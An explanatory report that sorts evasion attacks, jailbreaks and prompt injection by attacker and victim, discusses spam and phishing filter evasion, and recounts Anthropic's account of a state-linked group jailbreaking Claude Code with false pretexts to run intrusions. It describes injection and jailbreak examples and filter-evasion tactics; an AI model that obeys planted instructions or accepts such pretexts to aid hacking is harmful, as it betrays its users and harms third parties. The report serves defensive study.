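# Who the Adversary Is in Evasion Attacks, Jailbreaks and Prompt Injection

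## The parties to an attack and the three kinds of attack

An attacker can make a machine learning system misbehave without breaking into any computer, by giving it an input designed to cause the misbehavior. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples and have studied them for more than a decade. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which could put a picture in the wrong category after a minimal change to it. Language models brought new versions of the problem because they answer questions, read other people's documents and, when they work as agents, act on what they read. Agents are models that can use tools, for example to read mail, browse the web or make payments.

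Much of this research is not about any particular attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for studying adversarial examples. One is to find out how a system holds up against real adversaries, such as people trying to get past a content filter or a malware detector. The other is to learn the worst a system can do. For example, an engineer may want to know how a self-driving car handles the most hostile road scene possible, even if nobody would ever try to cause the crash. Who the attacker is hardly matters for the worst-case question, but it matters a great deal to someone defending a mail service or an office assistant, because a real attacker wants something in particular, can reach only some of the system's inputs, and stops when the attack costs more than it brings in.

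### The parties and the four questions

The developer trains the model and sets its rules. The deployer builds an application on the model and offers it to users, as a bank does with a chatbot on its website. A company that trains a model and runs its own chat service is both developer and deployer. The user makes the requests. The outsider is none of these but can write text that the model will read. For example, anyone who can email a person whose AI assistant reads their email is an outsider to that assistant.

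Four questions then sort out any given attack:

- Who writes the hostile input?
- Whom does the system serve, i.e. on whose behalf is it working when the input arrives?
- Who collects the result if the attack works?
- Who bears the harm?

Answering these questions establishes each party's role. A threat model also describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources they have. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes a threat model as the risks being evaluated and the actions and information available to the attacker.

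The attacker's goal should be specific enough to check. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, count an attack on an agent as successful only if the agent has carried out the attacker's target action, such as sending an unauthorized email. They assume that the attacker understands the system's whole design, following Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that security should never rely on the enemy's ignorance of how the system works. They leave open whether the attacker also knows which task the user is about to set. If not, the attacker must write text that works across many tasks. An attacker who knows which defense is in place can design an attack to get around it, which is called an adaptive attack.

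The two standard levels of access to a model are white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has the model, including its weights and internal calculations, and can compute which changes to an input will affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs.

Access also includes where in the model's input the attacker may put text, which is easy to overlook. Carlini's team tested an existing white-box attack on LLaMA, an open model that in their setup had chat training but no safety training, and let the attacker change up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack produced toxic output in 2% of test cases when the attacker's tokens came before the question and in 61% when they came after it. Both the model and the attack are old, but the gap is a reason not to quote a success rate without its threat model.

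Cost is the entry researchers fill in least often. Verma and colleagues address it indirectly when they rank attacks by the access needed. Anyone can type into a chatbot, but tampering with a model's training requires an insider's position or, they suggest, an intelligence agency's resources.

### Evasion, jailbreak and prompt injection

An evasion attack is an input designed to make a trained system, usually a classifier or a filter, give a wrong decision. For example, a spammer selling dubious pills rewords the advertisement until the mail filter classifies it as ordinary mail. The spammer can only reword it so far, because the recipient must still be able to understand the offer. The part of the input that must be preserved for the attack to be useful is called the payload.

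A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model and that gets it to produce output its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, some early ChatGPT users claimed to be researchers studying the harms of language models and asked for samples of what a model should never say.

In a prompt injection, an outsider places text in material that a model reads, and the model obeys the text as if it were an instruction. For example, a stranger emails someone whose AI assistant sorts their inbox. One line of the email asks for the latest sales figures to be sent to the stranger's address, and the assistant sends them.

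| | Who writes the hostile input | Whom the system serves | Who collects the result | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The attacker | Somebody else, such as the owner of a mailbox | The attacker | Usually the party served |
| Jailbreak | The user | The user | The user | Other people, or the developer's reputation |
| Prompt injection | An outsider | An honest user | The outsider | Usually the user |

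In a jailbreak, the same person writes the input, uses the system and receives the output. The developer therefore has to defend against its own customer, and the people it is protecting may have no connection with the service.

The four questions have nearly the same answers for evasion and prompt injection. The two attacks differ in what the system does with the input. A filter only classifies the input, so an evader can at most make it misclassify. An agent acts on the input, so an outsider who takes it over can use whatever the user has connected to it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

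### Why a language model can take text for an order

An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from its input. Clark's *Combatting malicious AI prompting* uses the example of a login form. The programmer's code is the instructions, the username and password are the input, and the code can check or clean the input before using it. With a language model, Clark writes, the input and the instructions are "the same thing". A deployer who wants a translation service writes a sentence asking for a translation into French and appends the customer's text. The model receives both as a single run of words. If the customer's text contains an instruction, only the wording indicates that the model should translate it rather than follow it.

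Hofer and colleagues explain that the software behind chat systems and agents turns the whole conversation (the deployer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have fetched) into one sequence of tokens, separated only by special markers that show where each part begins. The model processes an order inside a fetched email the same way as an order from the user, and whether it gives the email's order less weight depends on its training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines how well models tell their own privileged text from a user's untrusted text. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) summarized the paper's answer as bad news, saying that models cannot do it.

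The mix-up can happen without an attacker. In 2024 somebody built a demonstration chatbot that searched the documentation of one of Willison's own programs before answering. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The search had found nothing relevant and returned the closest match, a passage of release notes with an example of prompting a model to play a gerbil. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts, classes this as an accidental injection. By the four questions it is not an attack, since nobody wrote a hostile input and nobody gained anything.

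### The attacking user and the attacking outsider

Carlini and colleagues compare two attackers on language models. A malicious user types the hostile input directly, seeking output that goes against the developer's principles. They write that this attack does not need to be stealthy. A malicious third party feeds text to a model that an honest user is using to process outside material, such as incoming mail. In this case, they write, "there might be stricter constraints on a valid attack".

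They do not list the constraints, but some are easy to infer. The user may open the email and read it, so the planted text has to look innocent or go unnoticed. (Willison once imagined a police department putting white text on a white background in its reports to steer any journalist's model that analyzed them.) The outsider usually doesn't know what the user will ask for and often can't see the model's response, whereas a jailbreaker reads each refusal and tries another wording. An outsider can partly make up for this by testing the attack on a private copy of the same product.

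The claim about stealth also needs a qualification. A jailbreaker is the user, so there is no user to hide from, but they have reason to hide from the developer unless they run the model on their own hardware. On a hosted service, the developer can watch accounts, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list abuse monitoring and rate limits among the defenses against a hostile user.

Attackers face formally the same problem in jailbreaking and prompt injection. In slightly simplified notation, Hofer's group write the agent's input as x = C(f, a), where a is the text the attacker controls, f is everything the attacker has to take as given, and C is how the application combines them. The attacker searches for the a that maximizes P(y | C(f, a)), the probability of a desired response y. In their setting, which is prompt injection, f includes both the user's request and the deployer's instructions. If the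 user's request is moved from f to a, the formula describes a jailbreak. This is why techniques transfer so easily between the two. Hofer's group adapted two automated jailbreaking methods to injection, and Carlini's team expected their own attacks to be practical both for malicious users and for outsiders whose text an honest user copies in. A defender therefore often can't tell from the hostile text which kind of attack it belongs to.

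### The dispute over the words

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a text submitted for translation made GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, follow instructions in the text instead of translating it. Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a classic attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, so a visitor who types part of a command instead can delete a whole table. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it was looking extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

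People began to use "prompt injection" for any trick that makes a chatbot misbehave. In March 2024, Willison (2024) responded with a post called *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He argued that prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attempt to get round the safety filters built into the model itself. The distinction mattered to him mainly because the two attacks differ in the harm they can do. He thought at the time that the usual damage from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he knew of no real crime that had depended on one. The damage from prompt injection grows with what the application can access.

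In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) says he had always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a discussion on X persuaded him to separate the two. Learn Prompting, which hosts his post, lists Goodside, Willison and the researcher Kai Greshake among the participants.

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* instead classes jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection". In the programming site Real Python's paraphrase, this is the form in which the attacker's inputs make the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. OWASP replaced that edition in August 2026. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), and the ten categories listed in SC Media's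 *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) include no separate one for jailbreaking. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026) defines prompt injection as user input that alters a model's intended behavior. That definition would cover most jailbreaks, but the wording is the magazine's and may be looser than OWASP's own.

Academic surveys don't agree on the terms either. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang checked their scheme against OWASP's list and AI 100-2, the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute. They distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection but allow that jailbreaking "can be a subclass or goal of prompt injection". Verma and colleagues reverse OWASP's arrangement and put attacks that need only the prompt under "jailbreak".

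Writers use these terms differently mostly because they sort attacks by different things. Willison sorts by how an application assembles its text, Verma's group by the access an attack needs, and OWASP, in its 2025 entry, by what the input does to the model. This report sorts by who attacks whom, as Carlini does in distinguishing a malicious user from a malicious third party. "Jailbreak" means a user's attack on the developer's rules. "Prompt injection" on its own means an outsider's attack on a model that is working for an honest user, which many writers call indirect prompt injection. "Direct prompt injection" means that a customer's own input overrides the instructions of the company running the application. Willison's definition of prompt injection is broader than the unqualified term here because it covers attacks by both the customer and the outsider.

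The best argument for sorting attacks this way comes from Willison. He warns against buying a product that claims to detect prompt injection if its makers trained it on jailbreaks. Such a product may well catch a user who wraps a request for a napalm recipe in a story about a grandmother. It will probably miss an email containing a request to send the sales figures to a certain address, because nothing in that request is forbidden. The owner of the mailbox could make the same request word for word, and it is an attack only because of who wrote it.

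Some cases are still hard to classify. Real Python points out that an outsider can plant text that uses a jailbreaker's tricks. This report counts that as injection because an outsider wrote the text. Many chat applications keep part of their safety rules in the instructions they send with each request, so a user can sometimes, as Willison says, jailbreak a model through prompt injection. Whether that is a jailbreak or a direct injection depends on whether the user has overridden the developer's rule or the deployer's. Where one company is both, there is little difference between the two terms.

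## Spam and phishing filters

Spam is the oldest everyday example of evasion, and spammers and filter operators have been adjusting to each other for decades. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) describes the spammer as free to send any input that delivers the advertisement. Spammers create their own messages rather than slightly altering somebody's ordinary email. Some make a picture from scratch that contains the whole advertisement, to get past automatic detection.

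### How a few ordinary words get a message through

A simple spam filter gives every word a weight. Words that turn up mostly in spam have positive weights, and words that turn up mostly in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here wᵢ is the weight of word i, and xᵢ is 1 if the word appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't.

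Suppose the threshold is 5 and an advertisement for pills scores 7.0, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds four words that are common in office mail, such as "agenda" and "attached", each with a weight of −0.6. The score falls to 7.0 − (4 × 0.6) = 4.6, and the message gets through. The advertisement itself is unchanged, and the recipient can ignore the four extra words below it.

Two early papers made this kind of attack a research subject. Dalvi and colleagues' *Adversarial Classification* (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the filter's designer and a spammer, in which each change to a message counts against the spammer. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) studied attacks that add innocuous words to spam.

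The trick works because good words offset bad ones in this type of filter, so the spammer can leave the payload unchanged. Disguising the bad words is riskier because it degrades the payload. Gilmer and colleagues mention an earlier study by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who found that spammers were deliberately misspelling words that filters associate with spam, and who built a filter to resist the misspellings.

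The mailbox owner's interests also limit how strict the filter can be. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 would catch the message that scores 4.6, but it would also block every legitimate message that scores between 4.5 and 5. Losing an important email is worse for the owner than seeing an advertisement. Designers of spam filters already allow for this, as Gilmer and colleagues note, and their caution helps the spammer.

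### What an evasion can cost

A spam campaign is profitable as long as the chance of a sale per message, multiplied by the profit on a sale, is greater than the cost of delivering a message. Nobody outside the trade knew the chance of a sale until Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's operators sent orders to these computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of the intermediates and rewrote some of the orders so that the links in the spam led to harmless imitations of the advertised sites, where they could count visits and attempted purchases. They followed three campaigns totaling more than 469 million emails.

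The spam produced one sale for every 12.5 million messages, according to a BBC report cited in Buytaert's blog post *Spamalytics*, which has the same title as the study. The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy and sent about 347 million messages, so at that rate it would have produced about 28 sales.

Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that retail spam delivery cost under $80 per million messages. Paper mail cost at least $250 per thousand, about three thousand times as much. Yet even $80 per million is too expensive at a rate of one sale per 12.5 million messages, because sending that many would cost $1,000. Online pharmacies paid a commission of roughly 40–50%, so the average order would have to be at least $2,000 just to cover the sending. Anyone running a profitable campaign presumably spent far less on sending, which is plausible if they used other people's computers.

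The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling on what a spammer can spend on evasion. If an average order is $100 (an assumed figure) and the commission is 50%, the spammer earns $50 per 12.5 million messages, or $4 per million. That $4 has to cover sending, rewording and everything else, so nobody can reword messages by hand on that budget. Storm automated the rewording. Its servers sent message templates and word lists to hijacked computers, which filled in the template differently for every address so that no two messages were identical.

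A spammer might still pay for a more elaborate evasion, since it can be reused after a single payment. If a specialist charged $2,000 for a way past a filter, the spammer would have to use it in 500 million messages to earn back the fee, leaving aside the cost of sending. Whether that makes sense depends on how long the filter stays the same. These figures rest on one botnet in 2008, so they show the order of magnitude and not what spammers earn today. The business as a whole could still be worthwhile, since the BBC report put the revenue of big spam networks at more than $3.5 million a year, from hundreds of millions of messages a day.

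### Phishing pages that got past a commercial detector

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to collect passwords or card details. The attack depends on this resemblance, because the victim has to mistake the page for the real one. The detector, which runs before the browser displays the page, checks for the same resemblance.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how one security company's detector works. Deep learning models compare each new page with the genuine pages of the brands the company tracks, and output a confidence score for whether the page is imitating one of them. The system treats the page as phishing if the score is high and as an unrelated, harmless site if it is low. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts, because blocking them automatically would cause too many false alarms.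 A phisher therefore gains by making a page look a little less like the original, as long as people still fall for it.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether real attackers use the methods in the research literature. Many of those methods are white-box attacks, which use the model's gradients to choose changes to an input. At a research seminar in July 2022, attendees from industry said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese's group searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

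The researchers then obtained data from a well-known security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest, and screenshots of 100 evasive pages can be downloaded from their project page.

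Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the tally of tactics from those 100 pages. The most common, used on 25 pages, was changing the style of the company's name. The others were blurring the logo (23), cropping (20), leaving out the company name (16) or the logo (13), stretching the logo (11) and adding a background pattern (8). The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several tactics. None of these tactics requires knowledge of machine learning, and Apruzzese and colleagues say the techniques had been known for decades.

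The evidence is in some respects weaker than the paper's title suggests. Later papers, including Yuan's and Draganovic's, describe the 9,000 pages as evasions or false negatives, but the original presentation describes them only as pages the detector was uncertain about. They escaped automatic blocking, but that doesn't mean the detector classified them as harmless. The attackers' tactics are also inferred. Two researchers looked at each page and judged what the attacker had done to it, but only the attackers could confirm those judgments, as Yuan and colleagues point out. A blurry logo may be a deliberate evasion or just a bad copy. One of Apruzzese's closing slides answers the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The 100 pages do establish that an attacker could get a page past automatic blocking without computing gradients.

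### The person behind the filter

A phisher has to fool the user as well as the detector, and these two goals can conflict. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 470 people, who all knew the study was about phishing. Each person judged whether 15 web pages, shown as screenshots, were legitimate. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with genuine ones. The other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector, some from the set of 100 and some that the researchers had made to evade a detector they had built.

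The researchers had altered their own pages by adding small images at the bottom, inserting typos, making the password visible or changing the background. Only the typos made much difference to how many people the page fooled. Participants noticed them far more readily than the other changes, even though a new background is a much bigger visual change. People found the pages made by real phishers easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages. The changes that got those pages past the detector may therefore have lost the phishers some victims, although some of the pages may simply have been badly made.

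Draganovic's group gave their 126 participants no hint that the study concerned phishing. Most of the evasive pages the company supplied were poorly made, but a few well-crafted ones fooled most participants, including IT experts. A defender with limited time should presumably focus on the well-crafted pages first, as Draganovic and colleagues recommend.

Phishers can change their content only so much, because it must still convince a person. That limit disappears when only a machine will look at the content, as with web pages that defraud AI agents or papers whose authors try to deceive AI reviewers.

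### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence is limited but points the same way. IRONSCALES, a company that sells email security, publishes *Best of the Worst*, a regular roundup of phishing attacks it has caught. One 2026 edition describes five badly made messages that all reached inboxes. One misspelled Missouri, and another still had template placeholders where the recipient's details should have been. Another edition describes a fake message from a law firm that arrived as a Google Drive sharing notification. It passed all three standard checks on whether an email really comes from the domain it claims, because Google had sent it, so the attacker didn't need to disguise the sender. The attacks are real, although IRONSCALES has an interest in showing that other filters fail, and a handful of selected cases gives no failure rate.

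*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) covers a neighboring field, the detection of intruders on computer networks. It repeats Apruzzese's observation that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade these systems. It adds that such attacks are unlikely because outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients and the systems aren't designed for outsiders to query. The paper uses this claim to argue against resource-intensive defenses, so it is not a neutral source.

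An attacker without gradients may still do well. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests fuzzing, which means trying many random variations and keeping whichever works best. This would work much like a gradient-based attack, but with random choices in place of calculated ones. The lack of gradient attacks in the wild therefore partly reflects what attackers find convenient, and it doesn't prove that a filter is safe from a patient attacker.

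### The stop sign and the small-perturbation game

Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes a very different attacker from the spammer. Its best-known illustration is the altered stop sign: someone makes small changes to a sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognize it. The usual test of a defense is a game with fixed rules. The attacker receives an image x, drawn at random, whose correct label is y. They may add a change δ, but only a small one, and they look for the change that does the most damage:

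δ\* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ < ε

L is the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. The expression ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit on it. Measures of size include the largest change to any single pixel and the number of pixels changed. The researcher repeats the attack on many images and reports how often the model still answers correctly.

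Gilmer and colleagues found roughly these rules in well over fifty papers, many of which presented their results as a matter of security. They asked who would attack this way. Someone who wants to make cars crash at an intersection has no reason to keep changes to a stop sign small. They can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, while a subtle alteration takes expertise and may fail on the model the car actually uses. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing stop sign even when nobody is attacking it.

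The paper reviews other examples from the literature, with similar results. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets would do better with a spray that makes the license plate unreadable in photographs than with a plate that confuses only the software, since a human may review the picture. A malware author can rewrite a program in countless ways that preserve what it does, and has no reason to stay close to an existing file. The paper was "unable to find a compelling example" of a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that people can't distinguish from the original. A less noticeable attack would often be better for the attacker, for instance because it would last longer before anyone caught it, but a noticeable one could still succeed.

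Gilmer and colleagues give one example in which the attacker does start from a fixed original. Someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, and has to get it past an automated system that looks for copies of the broadcast. The stream can be visibly altered, but it has to remain recognizably the same fight, or nobody will watch it. Pirates crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen, and viewers put up with this to see the match for free. Gilmer and colleagues describe the viewers as colluding with the attacker. In phishing, by contrast, the person who looks at the result is the victim and has every reason to notice that something is wrong. How much an attacker can change therefore depends on what the people who see the result want, which a limit on pixel changes doesn't capture.

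They also tested whether a defense that succeeds in the game also works against a less restricted attacker. They took the strongest known defense for a standard set of handwritten digits, a defense that other researchers had repeatedly failed to break under the game's rules, and altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit readable. The defended model got every image wrong. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed about six attempts to cause an error.

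### The case for worst-case tests

The main reply is that such a test needs no real attacker, because it serves the other purpose Carlini's team named, finding out the worst a system can do. If a tiny change can make a model mistake a stop sign for something else, the model doesn't recognize stop signs the way people do, and its good results on ordinary test images may hide this.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, makes a narrower case for the game. He coined the term "adversarial examples" and coauthored Gilmer's paper. A researcher testing a classifier on unfamiliar images needs to know the correct labels, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. A small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so nobody has to relabel the image. The limit ε is therefore there to make scoring easier. Ideally it would be as large as possible without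 changing the correct label, whether or not people can see the change. Goodfellow considers the game useful for basic research, like the fruit fly in biology, because it is simple and still very hard to win, but he says it isn't a model of real-world security.

This answers Gilmer's objection for anyone who uses the game to study models, but a paper that claims to have made a product safer must still say from whom. The usual score is also a flawed measure of the worst case. It averages over randomly chosen images, and the attack only approximates the most damaging change, so a better attack may lower the score. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defenses that turned out to be weaker than first reported.

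The strongest defenses against worst-case attacks also tend to make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In Goodfellow's example with image classifiers, one defended model is the better choice only if at least 7.1% of the inputs are attacks. A mail provider might well face that proportion, but for a camera that almost nobody tries to fool, the defended model would make more mistakes overall.

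### How defenders cope

Mail filters have stayed in use without ever solving the worst case, partly because their operators can respond to new attacks. Goodfellow writes that the defender usually wins when the attacker goes first and the defender can train on the attacks, but that defending is extremely difficult when the defender has to commit to a model and the attacker then adapts to it. In spam the two sides alternate. In the example above, recipients report the message that got through, and the operator retrains the filter with it. The four office words now appear in spam as well, so their weights might shrink from −0.6 to −0.2. The same message would then score 7.0 − 0.8 = 6.2, and the filter would block it. The spammer has to find new words, but the old ones have also become less useful to the operator for recognizing legitimate mail. Similarly, analysts' verdicts on doubtful pages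 become training data for the next version of the phishing detector that Draganovic's group describes.

Defenders can also rely on features that are harder for an attacker to change than the wording of a message. A spammer can easily reword a message, but needs a machine to send it from. When mail providers began to block known spamming addresses in real time, spammers had to relay their mail through computers with no history of spam. According to Kanich and colleagues, this drove the creation of large botnets. Attackers can still exploit another sender's reputation, as the one behind the fake law firm's message did by using Google's sharing service. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about malware, where an imperfect classifier can still be useful if the features it examines are hard to alter.

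A third approach is to make each attempt take more effort. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, all of which mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop attacks that depend on volume, including probing the system with many queries, and only a few events reach the deep learning model in the last layer. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which message triggered it or why. A spammer has to get past every layer, so fooling the deep learning model alone is of little use.

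Evading a detector takes an attacker time as well as queries. Apruzzese's group looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing, so the winners may have saved queries by spending more time. Academic researchers rarely count that time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning the group found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and those figures covered only expenses.

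Spammers can respond to a better filter by sending more spam instead of giving up. The campaign described above earned $4 per million messages. If a better filter stops half of what used to get through, it earns $2 per million, and the spammer can make up the loss by sending twice as many, as long as a million messages cost less than $2 to send. According to Kanich and colleagues, filters did force spammers to send more messages, as well as to vary them, and by one estimate the total had passed 120 billion a day by 2008. A filter that halves the income per message therefore works best together with measures that make each message more expensive to send.

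Since attackers choose the easiest method that works, Apruzzese and colleagues see value even in defenses that stop only the more common attackers, those with limited knowledge. Makers of malware detectors have long worked on a similar assumption. Gilmer and colleagues report that companies often deploy statistical detectors knowing that a determined attacker could fool them, and use them against known malware families with unsophisticated developers, or to send suspicious files to the right human expert sooner.

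## The espionage campaign run through Claude

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign run through Claude. The attackers were customers who used the model as their own tool, whereas spammers and phishers have to get past a system that serves somebody else. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the operators GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "generative threat group", its term for people it has caught abusing AI.

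### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

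The operators used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs. They built a framework that connected it to ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks for several instances of Claude. These instances mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, the instances collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Claude also kept records so the operators could resume a campaign or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

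People approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in, using stolen passwords to get deeper into a network, and choosing which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In a summary of its report, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Even with Claude's shortest time and the operator's longest, Claude would account for 60 of the 70 minutes, or 86%.

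These figures leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. He also estimated that running the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people. The article's opening mistakenly says the group breached at least 30 organizations, which is the number it targeted, and it breached far fewer.

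### A user who attacks people outside the conversation

The attackers were Claude's users. They wrote the hostile input and collected the stolen data. The organizations they harmed took no part in the conversation and may never have used Claude. Anthropic describes the attackers' method as jailbreaking. The attackers misrepresented who they were and what the work was for, and Claude carried out tasks that Anthropic had trained it to refuse.

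The harm from a jailbreak is often indirect, because the user still has to use the text the model produces. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attacker and the target of a jailbreak are frequently the same user, which makes the consequences for other people harder to evaluate. But GTG-1002 had connected Claude to tools, so the model's output included commands that ran against other people's computers. In March 2024 Willison knew of no real crime that had depended on a jailbreak. This campaign may be such a crime, although critics dispute how much it depended on Claude.

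GTG-1002 was the user, so it could read every answer in full and reword any refused request as often as it liked. A spammer usually gets much less feedback, since a mail filter doesn't need to notify the sender of what it did with a message.

GTG-1002 could also disguise its requests without damaging the payload, which is harder for a spammer to do. The group could give Claude a false reason for scanning a network, and the scan would be just as useful as long as Claude accepted the reason.

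The drawback for the operators was that they had to use accounts whose requests Anthropic could record. A paid account normally leaves a payment trail too, although Anthropic doesn't mention using payment records in this case. Klein told CyberScoop that the usage logs showed the group working mostly from nine to six, taking weekends off and apparently stopping for a Chinese holiday. These details are circumstantial, and he gave more weight to overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese state groups, and to targets that fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security.

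Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would accept this exposure when it could use a private model. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. That is speculation, and the operators may instead have found Claude better at the work than any model they could run themselves.

### Why each request could look legitimate

Companies pay security testers to break into their systems and report weaknesses before criminals find them. Testers scan networks, write code to exploit flaws and check whether captured passwords work. GTG-1002 used the same tools as these testers, and according to Anthropic, each task it gave Claude appeared legitimate on its own.

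Requests that serve both attackers and defenders are called dual-use. A tester differs from an intruder in having the system owner's permission, normally through a contract that isn't part of the conversation. A tester can tell the model about the contract, but a spy can make the same claim. Whether the request is an attack depends on who owns the network and what the user will do with the results, and as with the email that asked for sales figures, the wording alone doesn't determine it.

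Refusing every dual-use request would shut out the testers. Suppose that 1,000 honest testers ask a model for help with a network scan for every attacker who does, and that one suspicious phrase is twice as common among attackers. Bayes' rule gives the odds that somebody who uses the phrase is an attacker:

odds after = odds before × (frequency among attackers ÷ frequency among testers)

The odds rise from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000, so a developer that blocked everyone who used the phrase would block 500 testers for each attacker.

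The history of an account provides more evidence. Suppose an account shows five suspicious features, such as simultaneous work on many unrelated organizations or the sorting of stolen records by intelligence value. If each feature is five times as common among attackers, and the features are independent of one another, the odds are multiplied by 5⁵ = 3,125. They are now about 3:1 that the account belongs to an attacker. That would justify an investigation, although about a quarter of the accounts flagged this way would still belong to honest testers. (In practice the features would overlap, so the evidence would be weaker.)

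An attacker can weaken this evidence by spreading the work over several accounts. If each account shows only two of the five features, the odds for each account are 25:1,000, or 1:40. The developer then has to link the accounts before it can see the pattern.

Data on banned accounts suggest that individual techniques reveal little about how dangerous an attacker is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, and gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. According to the study, GTG-1002 stood out because it had an AI agent chain the techniques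 together into a whole operation. Anthropic devised the score, so the 100 is its own judgment, but the technique counts don't depend on the score.

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now routes higher-risk dual-use requests through a verification program, so that defenders can keep using its models for such work. The program gives Anthropic information about the user that the text of a request can't provide.

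### How Anthropic found and stopped it

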